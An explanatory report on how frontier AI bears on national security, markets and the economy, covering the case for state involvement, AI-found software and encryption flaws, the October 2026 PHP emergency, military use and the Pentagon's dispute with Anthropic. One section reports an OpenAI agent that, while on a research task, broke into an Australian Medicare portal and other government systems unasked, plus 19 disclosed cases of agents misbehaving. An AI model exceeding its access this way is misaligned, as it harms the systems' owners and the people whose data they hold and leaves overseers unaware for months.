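# How frontier AI affects national security, financial markets and the economy, and why governments get involved

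## What frontier AI is and why governments take an interest in it

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, making images or operating a computer. Most earlier systems did only the one job their makers had built them for. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Because the term is relative, an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model within months. Only a few companies build frontier models, mainly because of the cost. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of an intergovernmental summit in 2023.

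Governments take an interest in frontier AI because the models can find software flaws that attackers could exploit, spending on them is large enough to move stock markets, and their use may change how much people produce and earn. Governments now buy and test frontier AI, fund parts of the industry, restrict what it may sell, and sometimes own shares in its companies.

The strongest models of late 2026 come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capability score. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model answered two unsolved questions about black holes during testing, designed three electronic devices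 that worked, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. Models with high scores are still unreliable at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its staff. In a test using real freelance projects, the best AI agent of July 2026 completed 15.8% to a standard that a paying client would accept, up from 2.5% when the test came out (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

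### Reasons for state involvement

A company normally decides when to release a product and how long to test it. Economists accept government interference where the company's profit is a poor guide to what everyone else gains or loses. For frontier AI, that argument usually starts with externalities, which are harms or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the one who makes it. For example, when someone uses an image model to make sexual pictures of a woman without her consent, the harm falls on her rather than on the model's developer.

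In a hypothetical case, a developer can release a model now or spend another month on tests that would remove its main danger. Releasing now brings in an extra $1 billion but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $210 billion. The developer would bear $10 billion of that in lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear $200 billion. Expected harm is the probability times the size, so it is $0.1 billion for the developer and $2 billion for everyone else. The developer correctly calculates an expected gain of $0.9 billion and releases the model. Society gains the same $1 billion but bears the full $2.1 billion of expected harm, for an expected net loss of $1.1 billion.

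The result depends on how society's gain compares with the developer's $1 billion. If having the model a month sooner is worth over $1.1 billion more to customers than they pay for it, early release is the right choice. If some of the $1 billion is business taken from a rival, society's gain is smaller than the developer's and the case for waiting is stronger. This second case is plausible because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

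The textbook remedy, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies to AI, is a tax equal to the harm that falls on others. A $2 billion charge for releasing early would turn the developer's $0.9 billion gain into a $1.1 billion loss, the same as society's, so it would wait. But nobody knows how large the harm would really be. Courts could instead make the developer pay after a disaster, but it could pay no more than it owns.

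Governments also have reason to get involved because a reliable test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a public good. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and its provider cannot shut out those who do not pay. Regulators, customers and rival developers can all use the test's result, although one organisation paid for it. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), private firms will therefore supply too few such tests, and the shortage gets worse as models improve, because testers must keep replacing tests that have become too easy. The state is also the only possible supplier of some tests. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological defence among the things that no company can replicate.

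Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm or market spreads and damages the whole financial system. If many banks used the same AI model to judge loans, one fault in it could lead them all to make the same mistake at once. In the mathematical model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), each user takes the system's fragility as given and ignores what its own reliance on AI adds to it, which makes systemic risk a kind of externality too. The EU's AI Act uses the term differently, for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models, whether or not it affects banks.

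Security scholars put more weight on strategic dependence, meaning reliance on foreign suppliers that a country couldn't quickly replace. Bogaart and colleagues calculate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) warn in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* that China would gain economic leverage over other countries if Chinese companies held a large share of the world market.

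The last reason is the distribution of gains, because an economy can grow while most of the new income goes to a few owners. Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, kept 56% of its revenue as net profit in its 2025 financial year, about five times the average for large American companies. Such gains can reach other people through the state. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a loop in which growth raises tax revenue without higher tax rates, the revenue pays for better public services, and those services raise productivity again. This loop is theoretical, and it works only if the growth produces income that governments tax and they spend the money well.

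### Exposure, adoption and measured effect

People disagree about how large the gains are, often because they confuse exposure, adoption and measured effect. Exposure is how much of the work in an occupation or industry AI could do or change, whether or not anyone uses it yet. Adoption is actual use. The measured effect is what has changed as a result, for instance in output, wages or the tasks people do.

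The best-known exposure figures come from a 2023 paper led by researchers at OpenAI. They counted a task as exposed if a tool built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. By that test, 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. The scores record what one model from early 2023 might have sped up, so they cannot show which workers need protection. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how policy studies came to use them as if they could. The scores are also fragile. The 2026 paper cites a replication with three newer models in which average exposure diverged by a factor of 3.6.

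Estimates of AI adoption differ between surveys of workers and surveys of firms. Surveys cited in *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that 26% of American workers used generative AI on the job in late 2024 and 43% in early 2026. Yet the US Census Bureau's business survey found that only 18% of firms were using AI in any business function as of March 2026. These figures can both be correct, because the worker surveys include people who use a chatbot on their own initiative, while the business survey counts a company with 50,000 employees only once.

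Exposure helps predict adoption. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) links a rise of 0.10 in a country's exposure score to about 203 more AI users per 1,000 working-age people. The effects of adoption are much less certain. Henseke used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI for their jobs. Workers in more exposed occupations were far more likely to use it. To separate AI's effect on a job from the tendency of people in fast-changing jobs to adopt it, he compared similar occupations across countries with more and less adoption. He found no detectable effect on the tasks people did. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when models were much weaker and few people used them, so the finding is poor evidence about 2026.

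Even researchers who look for effects directly must first choose a measure of exposure to AI, and that choice affects the size of their estimates. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares ten measures built from records of how people use AI products. All ten link higher exposure to lower employment after 2022, but the estimates differ by up to a factor of 1.9.

### Where profit and security agree

The reasons for state involvement are weak where profit alone would lead companies to do the right thing. Gertz and Kilcrease tried to identify those cases in a May 2026 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They name three American security interests: getting the benefits of AI while limiting its misuse, keeping its behaviour reliable and under control, and staying ahead of rivals, above all China. These interests can conflict, since a country that hurries to keep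 its lead has less time to make its models safe. Their analysis relies on dozens of interviews and reasoning about incentives, and does not measure what companies do.

Developers have more reason to compete on reliability when their customers are businesses, which tend to be cautious buyers. A power company will pay for reliability because it would face lawsuits and a damaged reputation if its AI system shut down part of the grid. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses, and OpenAI expects about 40% of its revenue to come from them by 2030, according to investor documents. But a buyer who wants the safer product may not be able to identify it, because developers write the safety documents they publish with each model mainly for technical readers and in no common format.

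Consumers put less pressure on AI companies, because someone may worry about her own data without considering whether the chatbot she uses also makes it easier to attack strangers. Governments would lose more in a catastrophe than any other customer, so they have the strongest reason to demand reliability. But they can also press a company to remove its safeguards, which Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about in the spring of 2026. When a company keeps a model for its own use, fewer people can misuse it, but nobody outside the company can check it.

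The conflict is clearest for chips. Chipmakers want to sell to China, but the US government wants to keep the best chips from reaching China. Gertz and Kilcrease do not conclude that the United States should keep its technology at home, because if it refuses too many other countries, they may build on Chinese equipment, as many did when the Chinese company Huawei sold them 5G mobile networks.

The number of developers also affects how easily a government can control frontier AI. A single dominant developer would be easier to watch, but the country might depend on it so heavily that the government could neither let it fail nor discipline it. If there were many developers, the government would struggle to control who gets dangerous capabilities, and each developer would be tempted to spend less on safety. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safeguards take 5% to 16% of the computing power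 used to run leading models. They expect a handful of strong rivals, which they think a government could steer fairly easily.

### Forms of involvement

Governments can take five roles, which the table lists from the weakest to the strongest.

| Role | What the government does | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys AI and sets terms in the contract | Federal and military purchasing |
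| Tester | Examines models and reports what it finds | Evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Funder | Pays for research, factories or infrastructure | Support for chip plants under the CHIPS Act |
| Gatekeeper | Forbids or licenses a sale, export or release | Export controls on advanced chips |
| Owner | Holds shares in a company | A 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel |

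The order reflects how far the state can override a company's decisions. A company can refuse a contract or a subsidy but must comply with an export control. Gatekeeping also includes the 2026 restrictions on model releases, and proposals for the state to hold shares in AI developers would extend ownership beyond chip companies. The order is rough, since a customer as large as the Pentagon may have more influence than a small shareholder.

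The most contested question is whether the government should only test models or also be able to block their release. OpenAI wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but not to let CAISI block the release. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In the invented case above, such a test might reveal the $2 billion of harm to others without making the developer pay for it. The developer would wait only if publicity raised its own expected cost from $0.1 billion to more than $1 billion. That could happen if large customers read the findings and stopped buying, but it is much less likely if most of the buyers are consumers.

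### The case against

Intervention can also make things worse. Developers know what data they trained a model on and how it did in internal tests, and officials often do not. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power each time it answers, which those rules do not count.

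Officials may also favour particular firms, on purpose or not. A government that owns a tenth of Intel gains when Intel does well, and also writes the rules for Intel's competitors. OpenAI asks for a framework that does not lock today's industry structure into law, though it is one of the companies such a law would protect. Gertz and Kilcrease, who favour a good deal of intervention, complain that companies too often invoke national security to win softer regulation.

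Delay can also do harm. In the invented case, waiting a month is harmful if customers would have gained enough from the earlier release. Gertz and Kilcrease think that detailed rules written now would probably backfire by stopping useful work while missing new dangers. They prefer disclosure, clearer legal liability, insurance and government purchasing. The argument from market failure is also weaker for frequent, minor accidents. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), there is far less sign that developers' incentives are distorted for these accidents than for catastrophes. The case for government involvement is therefore strongest for rare, very large harms, with which officials have the least experience.

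## AI that finds software flaws and weakens encryption

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for example to steal data or take control of a computer. Most flaws never hurt anyone, because someone must first discover the flaw and then write an exploit, a working method of using it. In a practice called disclosure, well-meaning discoverers tell the software's maintainers privately and give them time to write a patch, a new version without the flaw. Everyone who runs the software must then install the patch, and attackers with an exploit can do damage until their last target has done so.

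Frontier AI makes it much easier to find and exploit software flaws. Writing and installing fixes is harder to speed up, because a maintainer must check that a fix doesn't break other programs, and a hospital can't restart its computers whenever it likes.

Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and its maintainers can fix 10 a week. If researchers also find 10 a week, the maintainers fix each flaw as it comes in and finish after 100 weeks. If AI raises discovery to 50 a week, researchers find all 1,000 flaws in 20 weeks, but by then the maintainers have fixed only 200. The other 800 are known but unfixed, and the last fix still comes in week 100. The only gain is that the maintainers can choose to fix the worst flaws first. If AI also lets the maintainers fix 50 a week, they finish in 20 weeks.

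Making software flaws easier to find should favour defenders in the long run, because they need to fix each flaw only once and can check new code with the same tools before releasing it. Until the existing flaws are fixed, though, attackers can search the same code with similar models and may find the same flaws. Releasing a patch can also put people who haven't installed it in more danger, because attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the new version with the old.

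### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for general release. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits and rated the model above all but the most skilled human security researchers. When it later expanded the programme, Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access.

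Sceptics suspected exaggeration, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed its release. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found the sceptics partly right. Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, and about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better it was at finding flaws in practice. Recorded discoveries had jumped under Glasswing, but so had spending on the search for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might also have found many more.

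British government testers reached a similar view of the model's ability to attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reported further progress on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a known answer, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, the model broke into vulnerable networks much faster than a person could, but the testers could not determine whether it could do the same to well-defended ones.

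It matters if models get better at exploiting software flaws, even if they get no better at finding them. Maintainers have always left some known flaws unfixed because nobody could see a way to use them, and a model that is good at writing exploits makes that much riskier. Cyber ability also determines which models the US executive order of 2 June 2026 covers.

### The backlog in 2026

By mid-November, the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026). VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

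When the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays at 1.4%, attackers exploit twice as many flaws. If the 2025 total was 50,000, attackers exploited about 700 of them. At the same rate, they would exploit 1,400 out of 100,000. The share would have had to fall to 0.7% to keep the number at 700.

These figures don't show that attackers did twice as much damage. An exploited flaw may have one victim or a million, and a gang of fixed size may use a new flaw instead of an old one. But the count may be too low, because it includes only exploitation that someone noticed, and attackers had little time to use flaws recorded in the autumn.

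Fixes seem to lag far behind discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. The ledger may understate the repairs if maintainers fix flaws and nobody updates the entries, but a great many fixes would have to be missing for the true share to be much higher.

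More reports also mean more bad reports. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the small group of volunteers and contractors who handle security for PHP, a free programming language behind some 70% of websites. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the group published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

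### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A few days later, the same team faced worldwide alarm over a flaw in PHP, which tested the fear that attackers with AI would exploit flaws before they were patched. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the problem to 2024, when a developer fixing something else noticed signs of a fault in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. The security team thought an attacker might be able to use the fault but knew of no way to do so. Every fix they considered had a drawback, such as forcing changes on many other programs. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the developers, now calls the delay "a structural failure".

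AI-assisted research made this theoretical worry urgent. Earlier in 2026 the foundation had helped to scan PHP with Claude Mythos, but it says later reports made the danger clear. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July and reported 12 days later that an attacker could take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, which shows that two groups can find the same flaw independently. The patches came out 71 days later, on 21 October, and the team used part of that time to get fixes privately to the largest web hosts.

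Word of the flaws leaked on 20 October, before the planned release. Attackers may have known already, since Amazon later found attempts to use the flaws dating from 17 October (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Banks in Japan went offline. The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Some of the early harm therefore came from precautions and disruption rather than from known break-ins.

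By 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation. The only confirmed successes were on decoys, servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. One researcher recorded 35 working attacks on servers he had deliberately made easy to break into. Two security firms had withdrawn earlier reports of successful attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reports that a laboratory in Delft had logged over 50,000 attempts from 70 countries on its decoys and sensors, with the busiest hour that morning.

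Three days later, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that one security firm had seen at least six successful exploitations. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group that had broken into 24 firewalls, devices that guard the entrance to a network. The group concentrated on a network affiliated with the US government. Dream also found signs that the attackers had used American and Chinese AI tools. The US cybersecurity agency declined to comment, so the account of the campaign rests on Dream's work alone. If it is right, most of the break-ins took place on 23 and 24 October, while experts were still saying that no attack had worked. The absence of reports on 26 October made mass exploitation unlikely, since it would have been hard to miss, but did little to rule out a few careful attacks.

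Whittaker (2026) had expected mass hacking, and in *PHP had a rough week for security* he gives two reasons why it didn't happen. Most of those who knew about the flaws kept quiet long enough for the big hosts to install fixes, and the flaws were hard to exploit. That difficulty was luck and may not last, because the security firm Trail of Bits said it had built an exploit that works on ordinary servers, though it did not release it. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left by an incomplete October fix.

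Defenders won this race with a ten-week head start, which they might not have next time. PHP is also free, so companies that depend on it can leave others to pay for its upkeep, and Whittaker notes that large technology firms don't pay their share. The same public-good problem leads private firms to supply too few safety tests. A public grant from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the 2024 audit that led to the first signs of the fault.

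### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects passwords, bank payments, medical records and military messages as they cross the internet. Related techniques produce digital signatures, which prove that a software update comes from its maker or that the owner of some bitcoin approved a payment.

Much encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers instantly, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to recover the primes from the result with any published method. If someone finds a shortcut for such a problem, every product that relies on it becomes weaker. Organisations then have to replace the method everywhere, because fixing one program doesn't protect the others. Replacing the method also doesn't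 protect messages that a spy has already recorded, because the shortcut would let the spy read them years later.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses of this mathematical kind in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models in recent months. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, and that they had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or say how much weaker those algorithms now are, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

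The US standards agency NIST chose the newer "post-quantum" standards to withstand future quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses do not affect the standards. Both companies will move their own systems to them by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

The official warnings had come first and did not quite agree. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications, described the discoveries as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They could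 both be true if the weaknesses take great effort to use. The risk also depends on how long information must stay secret, which is a few minutes for a card payment but may be decades for the name of an intelligence source.

The closest thing to outside confirmation came from Britain. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse also clarified that the discovery was separate from a theoretical quantum attack that Anthropic had published on 30 November, which many people assumed was the subject of the NSA's warning. Anthropic's attack targeted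 the standards that are meant to replace today's encryption, but the NCSC had already judged that it did not threaten them, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. After the US warning, the NCSC advised urgent action on the switch to the new standards and pointed organisations to its existing timelines.

The secrecy gives organisations time to switch before anyone can copy the discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse. But the secrecy also means that almost nobody can check this. Only the two companies and the officials they consult know where the internet's protection is weak, so a bank in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya has to take their word for how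 fast to move. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing their research would not help, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. The fact that two laboratories found weaknesses within months of each other supports their argument. It is also a reason for organisations to switch quickly, because others may not report what they find.

Investors reacted before they knew what the weaknesses were. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) reports that bitcoin's price fell sharply. The Financial Times had reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance. But bitcoin's signatures depend on different mathematics, elliptic curves, and the companies did not say whether that was safe. After their announcement, the price rose about 3%, from roughly $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.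 These movements are evidence of how worried investors were, but not of whether bitcoin can be broken. Investors have reason to worry more about bitcoin than about a bank, because a bank can change its own systems, whereas no company runs bitcoin and its users would have to agree on a new method.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps without supervision, can break into systems even when nobody has asked them to. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal, a website with data on Australia's public health insurance. It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*) when it found a way to make the server run its instructions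 without a password.

The agent reached four Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's own account. OpenAI noticed this about two months later, in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after a different incident. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Staff read the email the next day but did not tell the national cyber agency until 15 September, and the department did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Internal messages published later showed delays and worry in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

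Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The usual safeguards against misuse would not have stopped the incident. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and block customers who make them, but a request for health research is harmless. An agent that is good at finding flaws may bypass access controls that stand in the way of finishing its task. Preventing that requires limiting which systems an agent can reach and monitoring it while it works.

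*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from OpenAI, and nobody has published how many tasks its agents completed without trouble, so the cases can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave. They do show that a government can suffer an intrusion with no enemy involved and learn of it months later from the company responsible.

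### How AI strengthens defence

The same abilities have helped defenders in every case where people rather than an agent looked for flaws. Researchers used AI to find how to exploit the old PHP fault and reported it to the people who could fix it. The encryption weaknesses had always existed, and organisations can now replace the affected methods before the public learns how to attack them. AI also helps PHP's security team check reports and group those with the same cause, although a person still makes every decision.

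Formal verification could go further and rule out whole classes of flaw. Testing tries only some inputs, so it can miss flaws that other inputs would trigger. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, which a computer checks step by step, to show that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. The obstacle has always been the labour. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system.

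In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, which are pieces of code that other programs reuse (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, October 2026). In some cases Claude had first found and patched bugs that would have made the proof impossible. The project is stronger evidence that AI helps defenders than a count of discovered flaws, because finding 100 flaws doesn't show how many remain, while a proof shows that the code has the property being checked.

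But the proven property may be narrow. In the case of a library for one family of chips, the proofs show that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error. They cover only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. They do not show that the library is free of other kinds of mistake, or that a program using it is secure. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the world's software.

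Old systems will be the last to benefit from AI that finds software flaws. A power station or water company may run software that its maker no longer patches and that is expensive to replace. In the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), British officials warned that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations with long-standing weaknesses for AI to uncover, and that the country faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This forecast comes from an agency whose job is to make people prepare, but its advice to spend more on resilience now would be sound even if the attacks took longer to arrive.

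## Military, intelligence and biological uses

Apart from cyber operations, most military uses of frontier AI resemble office work, in which a model reads more material than a human staff could and drafts something for a person to check. But much of the material is secret, and a mistake can kill someone.

### What armed forces use the models for

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and it was the first AI model on the military's classified networks. According to Air Force Times, the US military now uses AI to target weapons, plan operations, handle classified material and analyse information. The table also covers logistics and software, and shows where errors can occur in each use.

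| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Where error enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence | Intercepted messages, images, reports | Summaries, translations, ranked lists | A source is false or old, or the summary omits the one report that matters |
| Planning | Orders, maps, available forces, weather | Draft plans and comparisons of options | The plan breaks a constraint or rests on an invented fact |
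| Logistics | Stock levels, repair records, routes | Delivery schedules and warnings of shortages | The records don't match what is in the warehouse |
| Targeting support | Sensor data, intelligence files, lists of protected sites | Possible targets, matched with weapons, for a person to approve | The file on a building is out of date, or the person approves too quickly |
| Software | A request in plain words, existing code | New programs and database queries | The code runs but gives a wrong answer or contains a vulnerability |

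The war with Iran provides the clearest evidence that frontier AI has been used in combat. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start replacing the Anthropic products that US forces were using in operations there. His statement confirms that the military used the models, but does not show how much they helped.

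The largest claim of an advantage comes from Palantir, which sells the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon uses Maven for intelligence analysis and targeting, and the system ran partly on Claude until 2026. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of labour to four.

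Four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds each. A person can approve a strike in that time, but can't check whether a building is still a barracks. Others may check this earlier or later, and Sankar says targeting is a process in which AI does not pick the targets. But if everyone trusts the step before, an old error in a file can go uncorrected. Sankar's interviewer asked him about a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Bloomberg had investigated in September. Outsiders can rarely tell what part software played in such a strike, because the military holds the records. Sankar's figures are evidence that planning is faster, but not that it is more accurate.

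The evidence on desk work is anecdotal. Officials quoted anonymously by Fine Day Radio said the loss of Claude sent staff back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel and frustrated programmers who had relied on its coding tool. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that another official pays for Claude at home and said 20 minutes with it achieves as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, where users cannot build agents or connect a model to their email. None of these accounts includes a figure for logistics.

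### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, for offensive cyber operations and for some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

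In autumn 2025, during talks on adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include a clause permitting any lawful use.

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already bar the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). If that is right, the disputed terms would have forbidden almost nothing that was otherwise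 allowed. The Pentagon still had a reason to refuse them, because the two sides might disagree during an operation about what a term covers. Michael told the court that Anthropic had offered exceptions if the military called the company in real time to ask. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military that depends on an AI model can't plan around a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses.

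Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, given the consequences of a mistake. It objected to surveillance because lawmakers had not written existing law with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully hold records on millions of people that no analyst has time to study, but a model could analyze them all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

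On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March.

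Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, said on 27 February that he shared Anthropic's limits. Hours after the government acted, OpenAI announced a deal to supply ChatGPT for classified work. It said it had sought similar protections, but it later had to amend the agreement, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Fortune (2026).

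### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a military system. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier.

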